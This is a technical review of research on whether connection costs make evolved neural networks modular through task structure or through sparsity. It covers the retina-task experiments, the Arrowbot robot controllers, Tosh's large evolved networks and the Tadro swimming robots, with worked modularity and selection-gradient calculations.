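| Performance and squared length | 0.42 | 56% | 39% |
| Performance and number of links | 0.36 | 52% | 10% |
| Performance and squared length, inputs shuffled | 0.35 | not reported | not reported |

Both variants produced much more modularity than selection for performance alone, and neither differed significantly from the standard cost. With shuffled inputs, many of the evolved modules still separated the left half of the task from the right, even though the pixels of each half were no longer adjacent. Geometry is therefore not necessary for connection costs to increase modularity.

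Connection length may still contribute. When the cost was based on the number of links instead of their length, the share of networks with a separate node for each half of the question fell from 39% to 10%. This difference matters because a node that computes the answer to one half is stronger evidence of functional modularity than a division of the inputs, though Clune and colleagues call the difference minor. Penalizing length seems to help evolution find networks in which each half solves its part of the problem before the results are combined.

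The 52% figure is the most informative in the table, because a cost on the number of links does not depend on where they run. Suppose the four left pixels feed one node, the four right pixels feed another, and both nodes feed a chain of three nodes that ends at the output. This network has 12 links and a Q of 0.50, using the version for directed links. If two left pixels trade places with two right pixels, the number of links and Q stay the same, but the modules no longer match the task.

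There are 35 ways to divide eight inputs into two groups of four, and only one separates left from right. If the cost produced sparse networks with two arbitrary groups of four inputs, the groups would match the left and right halves in about 3% of runs, but they matched in 52%. Sparsity could explain why there are modules, but the structure of the task must strongly influence *which* modules evolve. The task isn't enough by itself, though, because no network evolved for performance alone had this division.

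The two logic tasks gave similar results. One consisted of five separate problems, each of which was to determine whether exactly one of two inputs was on, and the other combined problems of this kind in a hierarchy. With a connection cost, evolution produced separate modules for the separate problems in nearly every run, and without one it almost never did. The network with the lowest connection cost that solves five unrelated problems has five disconnected pieces, and its modularity would be 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 if the pieces had equal numbers of links.

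### A random objective and a bias towards losing links

Any second objective can keep mediocre performers in the population, which might help evolution explore. The apparent effect of connection cost could therefore come from having any second objective. To test this, Clune and colleagues replaced the connection cost with a random number assigned to each network and selected for high numbers. Modularity and performance were both significantly lower than with either connection cost, so the effect depended on which second objective was used.

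The strength of the cost mattered less. On the fixed retina task, modularity rose whether the cost affected selection 10% of the time or all of the time. But when the task kept switching between "both halves" and "either half", a cost applied every time produced mostly networks that performed poorly and had strange wiring. Selection always favored a low connection cost, while frequent task changes often removed the advantage of performing well.

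With weaker connection costs, penalising connections while switching between the two questions produced more modularity than penalising connections alone. This fits the idea that sparsity amplifies other causes of modularity, but the evidence would be stronger if the networks with and without switching had equal numbers of links.

In another experiment, Clune and colleagues removed the connection cost and made mutations that delete links up to ten times as common as mutations that add them. This would have been an ideal test of whether sparsity produces modules without any selection against links if the networks had become sparse. But they kept about as many links as before and did not become modular. Selection for performance presumably preserved the links, since losing one often harms a working network. The result shows that a moderate bias in mutation can't replace a connection cost on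 this task, but it doesn't show whether sparsity would have produced modules.

### A task without separate halves

Clune and colleagues also gave networks a task meant to have no modular solution. The networks had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, and each run again lasted 25,000 generations. The connection cost raised Q on this task too, and the increase was highly significant. But the networks were less modular than those evolved under the same cost on the original retina task (p = 0.0011).

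The rise in Q on the non-modular task is the best support for the sparsity explanation in these experiments. That task had no separate left and right questions for modules to match. If modules that form under a connection cost only reflected the parts of the task, the cost should have had little effect on Q.

This argument depends on the task having no parts, but the task can be partly split. A network could count the active pixels on the left, count those on the right, and add the two. Each half would then have to pass on a number from 0 to 4, instead of the yes or no that is enough on the original task. That takes more communication between the parts, but it doesn't rule out modules. Some of the rise in Q could therefore come from this partial split rather than from sparsity.

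The modular task produced more modularity at the same connection cost, which seems to favour task structure as the explanation, but the networks may still have differed in density. If counting pixels takes more links than finding two objects, the networks for that task would have a lower Q simply because they were denser. The difference between the tasks is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0011), but the p-value doesn't show whether it comes from density or from the way the links are arranged.

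The arrangement of links alone could produce a difference of this kind. The 12-link network described above, with separate branches for the left and right pixels, has a Q of 0.50. If all eight pixels instead feed a single node, followed by the same chain of three, the network has 11 links and a Q of 0.26. A task that favoured gathering all the inputs at one node could therefore produce networks that are much less modular at almost the same density.

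### Without a density-matched score

Every modularity score in these experiments is a raw Q, so the same uncertainty affects the main result. The networks evolved with a connection cost had significantly fewer links than those evolved without one, and also fewer nodes. In Espinosa-Soto's random ten-node networks, going from 50 links to 20 roughly doubled Q without any selection. The main result, an increase in Q from 0.18 to 0.42, is only slightly larger in proportion. The two kinds of network are too different for the comparison to be a proper correction, but it shows that sparsity could plausibly account for much of the increase.

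A later experiment with a cost on the number of links is ambiguous in the same way. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting*, simulated animals had to learn which foods were safe in alternating seasons. The cost reduced the median number of links from 82 to 35.5, and sparser networks were more modular. But the share of networks with the reward and punishment inputs in a separate module also rose, from 4% to 31%. The paper attributes modularity to "the pressure for both functionality and sparsity", which gives the task a bigger role than the sparsity explanation does.

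A density-matched comparison would be fairly easy for the retina networks, since Clune and colleagues put their data and code in a public archive. One could compare the final networks from both tasks with shuffled versions whose links still connect the same layers. If the evolved networks were no more modular than their shuffled versions on either task, sparsity and the layout of the layers would be enough to explain their Q. If they were more modular only on the retina task, the extra modularity would have to come from how evolution on that task arranges the links.

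## A robot whose body decides whether modular control exists

Even the non-modular retina task can be partly split into left and right halves. Bernatskiy and Bongard (2017) constructed a control task and proved that none of its solutions splits into separate parts. They also showed that moving the robot's sensors makes such a split possible.

The Arrowbot is a motorised version of a road sign with several arrows. Its N segments form a column on a fixed base, and each segment has to point at its own target. A motor turns each segment relative to the one below, so turning a segment also turns all the segments above it.

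The idea came out of earlier work on robots whose bodies evolve. Bongard, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2015), in *Evolving Robot Morphology Facilitates the Evolution of Neural Modularity and Evolvability*, simulated an arm with a gripping hand, which evolved a useful degree of modularity when its body evolved along with its controller and selection also favoured consistent behaviour. It wasn't clear why the body mattered. The Arrowbot is simple enough that the reason can be worked out by hand.

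### What the sensors measure

Let A_i be the direction segment i points and T_i the direction of its target, both measured from the base. Let r_i be the angle of segment i relative to the one below it, so that A_i = r_1 + … + r_i. Each segment has one sensor that measures r_i and another that measures the angle between the segment's target and whatever that sensor is mounted on.

The controller is linear. Each motor's speed is a sum of sensor readings, each multiplied by a weight of −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means there is no link. Any of the 2N sensors can link to any of the N motors, so there are 2N² possible links, or 18 for a robot with three segments.

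The placement of the target sensors determines how much of the calculation the body does. A sensor mounted on its own segment reads T_i − A_i, which is the error the motor has to correct. A sensor mounted on the base reads only T_i, so the controller has to work out from other sensors how far the segment is from its target.

Suppose a robot's two segments point correctly at targets at 30° and 50°, and the first target then moves to 40°. Segment 1 turns by 10° and carries segment 2 to 60°. If each sensor is on its own segment, the second sensor now reads −10°, and motor 2 turns segment 2 back. If both sensors are on the base, the second sensor still reads 50°, so motor 2 can correct the error only if it also has a link from one of the first segment's sensors.

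### Three links or eight

With each target sensor on its own segment, the following controller solves the task:

$$\dot r_i = T_i - A_i$$

Here ṙ_i is the speed of motor i. Segment 1 turns until its error is zero. This may carry segment 2 off course, but once segment 1 settles, segment 2 does too, and so on up the column. The controller has N links, one from each target sensor to the motor with the same number. It can't have fewer, because a motor with no link would never move its segment. The links share no nodes, so the controller consists of N separate parts. The segments still affect one another, but only through the body.

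With all the target sensors on the base, the controller has to bring joint 1 to T_1 and every higher joint to T_i − T_(i−1), the difference between two neighbouring targets. The simplest way is to set

$$\dot r_i = T_i - T_{i-1} - r_i, \qquad T_0 = 0$$

so that each joint moves towards its correct angle and stops there. Motor 1 needs two links and every other motor needs three, for a total of 3N − 1. A robot with three segments therefore needs eight links instead of three.

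Bernatskiy and Bongard prove that no controller for this second body, linear or not, can consist of separate parts. With two segments, for example, joint 1 has to end at T_1 and joint 2 at T_2 − T_1, so both motors depend on T_1. Only one sensor measures T_1, so both motors need its signal and cannot belong to separate parts.

For longer columns, the proof works by counting target readings. Every motor must depend on at least one joint angle, or its joint would not settle, and every sensor must affect some motor. If the controller split into two parts with no sensors in common, the part containing joint 1 would need at least as many target readings as it has joints. The other part would need at least one more than it has joints, because each of its joints must settle at a difference between two targets. One joint needs two targets, two neighbouring joints need three, and so on. Together the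 two parts would need at least N + 1 target readings, but the robot has only N, so the controller cannot split this way.

All 3N sensors and motors must therefore belong to a single connected network. Connecting 3N nodes takes at least 3N − 1 links, so no solution can be sparser than the controller above.

### A high Q without separate parts

For three segments, the eight-link controller divides naturally into three groups, each made up of a motor and the two sensors with the same number. Six of the eight links fall inside these groups, and the other two join neighbouring groups. The degrees in the groups add up to 5, 6 and 5, out of 16, so

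$$Q = \frac{6}{8} - \frac{5^2 + 6^2 + 5^2}{16^2} \approx 0.41$$

That score is respectable for a network that can't be separated, and it is the highest possible for a connected network with eight links. McDiarmid and Skerman (2016) prove in *Modularity of regular and treelike graphs* that a connected network with m links scores at most 1 − 2/√m + 1/m, which is 0.418 for eight links. Scores for eight links come in steps of 1/256, and the next step above the controller's score exceeds that limit.

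Denser controllers for the same body score lower. In their 2018 follow-up, Bernatskiy and Bongard give a controller design that works wherever the sensors are. When all the sensors are on the base, this design sets motor i to T_i − (r_1 + … + r_i).

| Controller for three segments | Links | Separate working parts | Best Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors on their own segments, sparsest solution | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
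| Sensors on the base, sparsest solution | 8 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Sensors on the base, general design | 9 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Every possible link | 18 | 1 | 0 |

A connection cost that moved a population from the nine-link solution to the eight-link one would raise Q from 0.33 to 0.41, even though the task rules out separate modules. Something similar may explain the rise in Q that Clune and colleagues found on the non-modular retina task.

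The eight-link controller is no more modular than expected from its sparsity. Eight links can connect these sensors and motors in 80 ways that keep the number of links at each node the same. These networks have an average Q of 0.418, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the controller's normalised score is about −0.25. The average is slightly above the controller's Q because a few of the networks fall into separate pieces.

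The controller scores high on Q because it is a tree, with no spare links. *Communities and bottlenecks* (Bagrow, 2012) showed that trees can score very high on Q, even though their groups have as few internal links as a connected group can have. Cutting a single link detaches a whole branch, so the groups have very few links to the outside. One regular tree, in which every node except those at the tips has 11 links, scores about 0.91.

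When the robot has ten segments and all its target sensors are on the base, the sparsest controller has 29 of 200 possible links. Grouping neighbouring motors in pairs, along with their sensors, gives a Q of 0.66, about the same as for a network of three completely separate links. As more segments are added, Q approaches 1, but the controller never splits into disconnected parts.

A normalised score may not correct for this in larger robots. Bagrow found that the main branches of large regular trees passed a significance test that accounts for the network's overall sparsity. The Arrowbot's controller is a chain in which each motor shares sensors only with its neighbours, and most random rewirings of a long chain would destroy that order. A long controller could therefore score well above its randomly rewired versions. The difference would come from the task's structure, because each joint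 depends on only two targets, but it wouldn't mean that the task has separate parts.

### Disconnection as a definition of modularity

Bernatskiy and Bongard call a controller modular only if its network has more than one connected component, instead of using Q. They chose this definition partly because their proof is about connected networks. The definition also guarantees that changing the links in one component can't affect another component through the controller, which is the benefit people usually want from modules.

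The Arrowbot result therefore rules out controllers split into independent modules, though it allows controllers made of clusters with a few links between them. Controllers for either body can have a high Q. The result is a counterexample to the idea that making a solution sparse enough will eventually separate it into independent modules, but it is compatible with the claim that sparse networks have high Q.

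The definition is also crude. A single weak link between two large clusters makes a controller non-modular, even if its Q is high. A sensor with no links counts as a module of its own, so the three-link controller has six modules, three of which are unused joint sensors. A controller with one unlinked sensor and the other five linked to every motor would count as modular with 15 of 18 possible links, although its Q would be 0.

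Independent body parts aren't enough for separate control either. In *Morphological Modularity Can Enable the Evolution of Robot Behavior to Scale Linearly* (2016), a body counts as modular if moving only some of its motors changes some of its sensor readings but not all of them. Both Arrowbots pass this test, because the angle sensor's reading doesn't change when its joint stays still, but only one of them allows separate control.

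### Evolving controllers for the two bodies

Bernatskiy and Bongard evolved controllers for both bodies with three, five and ten segments. Selection favoured low pointing error and few links, and discarded every dominated controller. Each combination of body, size and starting population had 50 runs of 500 generations, with 50 controllers per generation. Each mutation changed one link. Half changed an existing weight, a quarter added a link and a quarter removed one.

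Some runs began with random controllers, which had about two-thirds of the possible links. The others began with controllers that had only one link, which added to the bias towards sparsity.

With the sensors on their own segments, the error fell almost to zero in 147 of the 150 runs with a sparse start, and the three exceptions all had ten segments. With the sensors on the base, none of the 150 runs with a sparse start did better than a robot that never moved. Random starts also did poorly with this body, and with ten segments most of them ended no better than they began. The gap between the two bodies widened as the robots got taller.

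The complete failure of the sparse starts follows from the selection rule. In each trial, all the joints started at zero and only one target was off-centre. When the sensors are on the base, a single link can't help:

- A link from a joint sensor does nothing, because the joint starts at zero and stays there.
- A link from a target sensor turns a joint at constant speed for the whole trial, which takes it about ten times too far.

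A controller with no links performs at least as well as any one-link controller and has a lower connection cost, so once a no-link controller appears, selection discards every one-link controller. Two links would be enough to make the top segment point correctly, but mutation adds only one link at a time, so evolution gets stuck at zero links. When each sensor is on its own segment, one link is enough to make the top segment point correctly. A second link then does the same for the segment below it, and so on.

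Bernatskiy and Bongard also explain why the search is hard from denser starting points. With the sensors on the base, a controller may learn to point the upper segments correctly given how the lower ones happen to move. A mutation that improves a lower segment changes that movement and will probably make the upper ones point the wrong way. Evolution therefore can't build on most partial solutions. With the sensors on the segments, the upper segments correct themselves when a lower one changes, so evolution can keep its progress.

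A stronger bias towards sparsity therefore sped up the search when a solution could be built one useful link at a time, and stopped it when useful links had to come in groups. But all these runs included a connection cost, so they don't show how much the cost slowed the search. The paper also reports pointing errors but not Q, so it doesn't show whether the controllers evolved for the second body had the high Q that the sparsest solutions for that body would have.

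In the 2018 follow-up, Bernatskiy and Bongard also let evolution move the sensors. A three-segment robot has 64 possible bodies, since each of its three target sensors can sit on the base or on any segment. In one set of 100 runs, the starting controllers were dense and a fifth of mutations moved a sensor by one segment. Evolution found the body with every sensor on its own segment in all 100. In further runs with robots of three, five and ten segments, it found this body reliably only if the connection cost counted in every comparison between controllers.

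The connection cost here favoured a body that made the control task separable, because controlling the parts separately needs only N links. If the sensors had stayed on the base, sparsity alone would not have divided the controller into independent parts.

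## Starting evolution from sparse networks

Every run with the two fixed Arrowbot bodies included a connection cost, so those experiments can't separate the effect of the cost from the effect of sparsity. One way to separate them is to start evolution from sparse networks and leave out the cost. If a connection cost produces modules only by moving the search to sparse networks, a population that starts with sparse networks should become modular without the cost.

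Bernatskiy and Bongard (2015), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Structural Modularity and Sparsity for Faster Network Evolution*, used this kind of start, known as sparse initialisation. They made each starting network by mutating an empty network once, which gave it exactly one link. Summarising the results in their 2018 paper, they say that modularity can evolve from such a start even without a connection cost, but tends to fall later in the run. When selection included a cost, modularity evolved faster from sparse starting networks than from dense ones, according to *Modularity and Sparsity*.

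The early rise in modularity fits the sparsity explanation, but it could happen without selection. A network with a single link has a Q of 0. In an Arrowbot controller with ten segments and 200 possible links, a second link placed at random has an 86% chance of sharing no node with the first, and two separate links have a Q of 0.5. If random links keep accumulating, Q must eventually fall, because it is 0 when all 200 are in place. Modularity would therefore rise and later fall in a population that gained links at random, so the rise isn't evidence that modules were useful. The later fall is more informative, because it suggests that a population doesn't stay modular just because it started sparse.

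### The distance from each start to a solution

In the 2018 experiments, a mutation to the controller adds a link 10% of the time, deletes one 10% of the time, and flips the sign of an existing link the other 80%. If the chosen change is impossible, such as deleting a link from an empty network, the algorithm picks again.

A dense start has about two-thirds of the possible links. On the separable body, where each target sensor is on its own segment, the sparsest solution has one link per segment.

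| Segments | Possible links | Links in a dense start | Links in the sparsest solution | Fewest removals from a dense start | Fewest additions from a sparse start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 33 | 5 | 28 | 4 |
| 10 | 200 | 133 | 10 | 123 | 9 |

With ten segments, a dense controller has to lose 123 links to reach the sparsest solution, while a controller with one correct link has to gain only nine.

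Chance alone won't close the larger gap. Only a fifth of mutations change the number of links, and half of those add one. Over 4,000 mutations, the length of the longest runs in the 2018 paper, the number of links would typically drift by about √(0.2 × 4,000) ≈ 28. A controller that started with 133 links would usually still have more than a hundred. With a connection cost, selection can keep the deletions and discard the additions, so at one deletion per generation, a controller would lose 123 links in 123 generations.

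### Why the early advantage can fade

Sparse controllers drift too, because nothing in the mutation rule pulls a network back towards having few links. A rule that makes a gene more likely to lose links the more it has, like the one in *Why don't the modules dominate*, would do that. If mutations are equally likely to add or remove a link and there is no selection, a network eventually spends about equal time at each possible number of links, so its average density is about one-half.

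How soon drift matters depends on the size of the network. If a three-segment controller mutated once per generation, it would drift from one link to an average of about eight of its 18 possible links within 600 generations. A ten-segment controller would reach only about 23 of its 200 possible links in 4,000 generations, so drift alone would leave it fairly sparse.

Selection for performance can add links much faster than drift does. In the Arrowbot, for example, the sparsest controller for the separable two-segment body has two separate links. If only the first target moves, segment 1 carries segment 2 off course by up to 37% of the full turn before motor 2 brings it back.

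Now add a third link, with a weight of −1, from the first target sensor to the second motor:

$$\dot r_1 = T_1 - A_1, \qquad \dot r_2 = (T_2 - A_2) - (T_1 - A_1)$$

Motor 2 now turns in the opposite direction to segment 1, so segment 2 stays where it was. If trials last ten time units, as they did in the 2017 experiments, the third link makes the average squared pointing error about fifty times smaller. Both errors are tiny, but an algorithm that ranks controllers by error alone still selects the controller with the smaller error. The third link also joins the two modules into one connected network and lowers Q from 0.50 to 0.17. In a taller robot, similar links between neighbouring segments would connect all the modules.

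Under a connection cost, the two-link and three-link controllers can both survive, because the first has fewer links and the second has less error, so neither dominates the other. Without the cost, the two-link controller disappears as soon as the three-link one appears. A sparse start can therefore help evolution find a modular solution, but it doesn't create selection pressure to keep that solution.

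Links can also be hard to remove once a controller depends on them, as in the retina runs with frequent deletions. Selection for performance eliminates harmful deletions but not harmless additions.

### Varying the strength of the cost

In their 2018 paper, Bernatskiy and Bongard compared the two kinds of start across the whole range of cost strengths. They varied the probability that a comparison between two robots would take the number of links into account, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They tested robots with three, five and ten segments, with 100 runs of each start at each setting, or 12,600 runs in all. Larger robots had larger populations and more generations: 50 robots for 600 generations with three segments, 100 for 1,600 with five, and 200 for 4,000 with ten.

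Both the bodies and the controllers evolved in these runs. Bernatskiy and Bongard measured the lowest pointing error in the population and how many target sensors were out of place in the body closest to the separable one, but they didn't report Q. A sparse start could therefore help evolution find better links, a body that needs fewer links, or both.

When evolution started from dense networks, both measures dropped sharply as the probability approached 1, and they dropped more for taller robots. When it started from sparse networks, errors were lower and fell faster at every cost strength, and the bodies were on average closer to the separable one. With three segments, a sparse start and no cost gave a final error comparable to a dense start with the full cost, so for this robot a sparse start could replace the cost as far as performance was concerned. The advantage of a sparse start was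 smaller with five segments and smaller still with ten.

Drift doesn't explain why the advantage shrank, since a ten-segment controller should stay sparse for longer than a three-segment one. Bernatskiy and Bongard had expected sparse starts to help less on tasks that take more generations to solve. The evolving bodies may be another reason. A three-segment robot has only 64 possible bodies, so a random population of 50 has a 54% chance of containing the separable one. The chance falls to about 1% with five segments, which allow 7,776 bodies, and to practically zero with ten, which allow 26 billion. Evolution from a sparse start therefore often needs only to add a few links in a three-segment robot whose body already suits them, but in a ten-segment robot it has to move most of the sensors first.

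The sudden improvement near full cost is partly a product of the selection rule. The algorithm compares each robot with every other robot in the population, and a single loss is enough to eliminate it. Suppose a sparse robot performs worse than k others, all of which have more links. It is safe in any comparison that counts links, but it loses any comparison that ignores them. If the probability of counting links is P, it survives with probability

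$$P^{\,k}$$

When P is 0.95 and half of the population performs better, this is about 28% in a population of 50, 8% in a population of 100, and 0.6% in a population of 200. Although a P of 0.95 sounds like a strong cost, it gives sparse robots very little protection in the largest population. Larger populations, as well as the harder task, could therefore be part of the reason the full cost matters more for taller robots. Because the protection depends on population size, these settings also aren't comparable with those of Clune and colleagues, who found that modularity rose on the retina task even when the cost affected selection only 10% of the time.

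### Separate parts or fewer links to search

When a sparse start or a connection cost makes evolution faster, the reason may be the smaller search that Bernatskiy and Bongard mention rather than the modules themselves, since modular networks tend to have fewer links.

A three-segment Arrowbot has about 387 million possible controllers, but only 7,177 of them have three links or fewer. A run with 50 robots and 600 generations can test up to 30,000 controllers. If the robot already had the right body and the search stayed among the sparsest controllers, evolution could find the solution by trying nearly all of them, without any help from modules.

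With ten segments, evolution can't find all the links at once by chance, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ controllers with exactly ten links and a run tests at most 800,000. It has to add the links one at a time and keep each one while finding the next. On the separable body, it can do this from the top segment down. At each step, about one in 400 possible additions is the right link with the right sign. If evolution always builds on the best controller so far, ten links take around 4,000 random additions, or 40,000 mutations, which is well within reach of a run. This depends on new links not disrupting the segments that already work, which is the benefit people expect from modules. The estimate doesn't rule out a further benefit from sparsity, since a controller with few links also has fewer that could interfere.

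In a set of runs with three segments and dense starts, robots whose bodies could evolve ended with lower errors than robots whose random bodies stayed fixed. In most runs, the error fell below that of a hand-designed controller only after evolution had found the separable body, though some took more than 50 generations after that. A controller has 18 possible links whatever the body, so moving the sensors didn't shrink the full search space. But a solution needs fewer links with the separable body, which also allows independent modules, so the sparsity and modularity explanations both predict faster progress once evolution finds that body.

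Mengistu and colleagues raise the same issue for their logic networks. Networks that evolved under a connection cost adapted faster to new problems. The researchers suggest that having fewer links to adjust could be one reason, and that sparsity might explain some or even all of the benefit they found from modular and hierarchical structure.

In one experiment, Mengistu and colleagues selected networks for high performance, low connection cost and *low* modularity at the same time. The resulting networks were no more modular than networks selected for performance alone (p = 0.23), but they still adapted significantly faster to a new problem. The researchers attribute the faster adaptation to hierarchy, because these networks were more hierarchical and solved more of the task's sub-problems. Since the cost also favours fewer links, sparsity could have contributed too. Either way, a connection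 cost can speed up adaptation without raising Q, and selection against modularity can keep Q low despite the cost.

Separating the explanations would require comparing how fast modular and non-modular networks with the same number of links improve on a task that both can solve. The two Arrowbot bodies don't allow this comparison because their sparsest solutions have different numbers of links.

### A modular region that gradual evolution didn't reach

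Networks that start sparse may not stay sparse long enough for it to matter. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (2016), Tosh evolved much larger networks for performance alone. They had 96 inputs in twelve groups of eight, 48 hidden nodes and one output. Each network had to respond strongly to 100 randomly chosen input patterns and weakly to another 156. Tosh and McNally had already found that a fixed modular design did this better than two non-modular designs of the same size, so a good modular solution existed.

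In each generation, every possible link between an input and a hidden node had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching on or off. After 10,000 generations, networks that had started with every link were no more modular than randomly rewired versions with the same number of links per input. They also performed worse than the fixed modular design. Tosh then started networks with no links between the inputs and the hidden nodes, and got the same result. Changing the mutation rates, the task and the size of the network didn't produce modules either. Tosh concludes that evolution by small steps gets stuck at mediocre, non-modular networks instead of reaching the better modular ones.

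The mutation rule removed the initial sparsity almost at once, so this result does not show that sparse initialisation fails. An empty network has 4,608 possible links, so it gains between four and five in its first generation. If selection did not affect the number of links, the network would reach a density of 43% after 1,000 generations and settle at 50%. The networks that started with every link ended with an average of 2,306 links, close to the 2,304 expected at 50% density. The 95% confidence interval, ±14.2 over 20 runs, is also about what independent coin flips would give. There is no sign that selection affected the total number of links.

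A network that gave each group of eight inputs its own four hidden nodes would need only 384 of these links, a density of 8%. Random switching constantly pushes networks away from that density, and Tosh's selection included no connection cost to counteract it. These runs are therefore good evidence that performance alone doesn't lead gradual evolution to modules, even when it starts from empty networks, but weak evidence about what would happen to networks that *stayed* sparse.

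Another of Tosh's variations comes closer to testing that. Networks started with every link and could lose links but never regain them. At a loss rate of 1 in 1,000 per generation, a link that doesn't affect performance has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 generations, so the networks probably ended with few links beyond those that selection preserved. They were less modular than their randomly rewired versions. Their raw Q may still have risen as they lost links, which is all that the simplest form of the sparsity explanation requires, but the surviving links didn't separate the twelve groups of inputs.

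Tosh built well-performing modular networks by copying whole modules instead of changing single links. Tosh evolved a network with eight inputs and four hidden nodes for 1,000 generations, then duplicated it, including its weights, and gave the copy its own inputs. The pair evolved together before the next duplication, and the process continued until there were 16 modules. Performance dropped after each duplication and took longer to recover in the larger networks, but it rose overall. Duplication creates no links between one module's inputs and another's hidden nodes, so evolution never has to remove such links, with or without a connection cost.

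## Swimming robots selected only for performance

Tosh's networks evolved for performance alone and did not become modular, but random mutation kept about half of their possible links in place. In *Modularity and Sparsity*, Livingston and colleagues also left out the connection cost, but they asked whether selection for performance alone acts on how many links a network has or on how modular it is. To their knowledge, they were the first to test the sparsity explanation with physical robots.

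### The robots and their controllers

The robots, called Tadros, are plastic food containers that float on water and swim by flapping a tail. Two light sensors on the rim send input to the controller. A third sensor, on top, only records how much light the robot gathers. In each trial, a robot started at the edge of a round tank three metres across, with a lamp above the centre, and swam for five minutes. Each robot started one trial facing the light and one facing away, and its fitness was the average amount of light it gathered.

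The controller has two input nodes, six hidden nodes and two output nodes. One output sets the angle of the tail, which steers the robot, and the other sets how fast the tail flaps. Of the 60 possible links, 12 run from the inputs to the hidden nodes, 36 run among the hidden nodes (including one from each node to itself) and 12 run from the hidden nodes to the outputs. As in the Arrowbot, each weight is −1, 0 or 1.

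Livingston and colleagues chose the weights of the first ten controllers at random, which gives 40 links on average and a sparsity of one-third. They tested ten robots in each of ten generations. The best controller passed unchanged into the next generation. The other nine were mutated copies, and fitter robots were more likely to be copied. Each weight had a 3% chance of mutating, so a copy differed from its parent in about two links.

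### Fitness doubled, but sparsity and modularity did not rise

Livingston and colleagues expected the best controllers to have one module for steering and another for speed, with few links so that the two would not interfere. They built such a controller by hand, connecting the left sensor to the steering output through one hidden node and the right sensor to the flapping output through another. They predicted that evolution would move towards this design, so that sparsity and modularity would rise with fitness.

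Mean fitness doubled over the ten generations (p < 0.001), but neither sparsity nor modularity showed a significant trend. Sparsity fell significantly after the first round of selection. Over the whole experiment, it ranged only from 0.30 to 0.43 (42 to 34 links), while Q ranged from 0.02 to 0.13.

| Controller | Links | Sparsity | Q | Light gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best random robot | 40 | 0.33 | 0.07 | baseline |
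| A mediocre random robot | 37 | 0.38 | 0.12 | a third of the baseline |
| Best evolved robot | 36 | 0.40 | 0.09 | nearly twice the baseline |
| Hand-built controller | 4 | 0.93 | 0.50 | nearly twice the best evolved robot |

The mediocre robot was sparser and more modular than the best random one, but it gathered only a third as much light and left no descendants.

Ten generations were too few for evolution to come close to the hand-built design. A line of descent that mutated in all nine rounds of reproduction would change about 16 weights. Even if every change deleted a link, a controller that started with 40 would still have 24. Mutation also works against sparsity, because mutating a missing link always adds a link, while mutating an existing link deletes it only half the time. Without selection, controllers would therefore stay at around 40 links, and a mutated copy of the four-link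 controller would gain an average of 1.7 links. The lack of a trend is weak evidence about where selection for performance would eventually lead.

### What a selection gradient measures

Livingston and colleagues then looked for selection within each generation. If the fittest robots in a generation are both sparser and more modular than average, selection might be favouring sparsity, modularity or both. Selection gradients can separate these possibilities. Lande and Arnold introduced the method in 1983, as Svensson (2023) recounts in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*. A trait's gradient is its coefficient in a regression of fitness on all the measured traits at once, so it estimates how fitness changes with that trait when the others stay the same.

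CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* describes a drought in 1977 that killed most of the finches on one Galápagos island. The survivors were larger in every trait that researchers had measured. The gradients showed that selection had favoured heavier birds and deeper beaks. There was no evidence that it had favoured longer beaks, which may have become more common only because large birds with deep beaks tend to have them.

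For two traits measured in standard deviations, such as sparsity (S) and modularity (Q), the relationship is

$$s_Q = \beta_Q + r\,\beta_S$$

where s_Q is the change in average modularity that selection causes within a generation, β_Q and β_S are the two gradients, and r is the correlation between the traits. If selection ignores modularity, β_Q is 0, but modularity still changes by r times β_S. Across the 100 Tadro controllers, r was 0.407. Selection that raised sparsity by half a standard deviation would therefore raise modularity by about 0.2 standard deviations without favouring it.

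*Testing biological hypotheses with embodied robots* (Roberts, Hirokawa and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study from the same laboratory, calls this kind of change a by-product. It distinguishes by-products from adaptations, which come from direct selection, and accidents, which come from chance.

### Selection on the links to the motors

The regression for the Tadros included modularity, the sparsity of the whole controller, and the sparsity of three sets of links: those among hidden nodes, those to the steering output and those to the flapping output. The sparsity of the two sets of motor links had the largest gradients, which were strongly positive in generation 7 and strongly negative in generation 8. In every generation, some measure of sparsity had a gradient at least as large as modularity's. Livingston and colleagues concluded that selection acted directly on the sparsity of the motor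 links and affected modularity only through its correlation with sparsity.

They estimated that correlation in a separate regression, which predicted the Q of all 100 controllers from the sparsity of their parts and explained 29% of the variation. The coefficient was 0.051 for the steering links (p = 0.003) and −0.014 for the flapping links (p = 0.03). Losing one of the six possible steering links was therefore associated with a rise in Q of about 0.009, and losing one of the six flapping links with a fall of about 0.002. The sparsity explanation requires Q to rise with sparsity, which was true of only one of the two supposed targets of selection. When selection favoured sparsity in both, the effects on Q partly cancelled out.

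### How strong is the evidence for a by-product?

The experiment was well designed to distinguish the two targets because the fitness score rewarded neither sparsity nor modularity. In that respect, the gradients support the idea that modularity can be a by-product. The overall correlation between sparsity and Q adds little evidence, since random networks show it too.

A bigger problem is that modularity did not increase in the Tadros, as it should have if it were a by-product. Roberts and colleagues had listed three predictions for a by-product: the trait increases along with a correlated trait, the selection gradient on the trait itself is zero or negative, and the gradient on the correlated trait is not zero. Selection may have raised modularity in one generation and lowered it in the next, but a by-product that fluctuates this way could not explain why modular networks exist. Long, Aaron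 and Doncieux (2018) later summarized the result in *Evolvability, Environments, Embodiment & Emergence in Robotics* without this qualification, describing modularity simply as a correlated by-product of selection on sparsity.

The gradients are also very uncertain, because each regression fitted five traits to only ten robots. Five columns of random numbers would explain, on average, 56% of the variation in fitness among ten robots. A trait's gradient would be significant at the 5% level only if the trait's correlation with fitness, after allowing for the other four traits, were at least 0.81. Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, recommend measuring selection on at least several hundred individuals.

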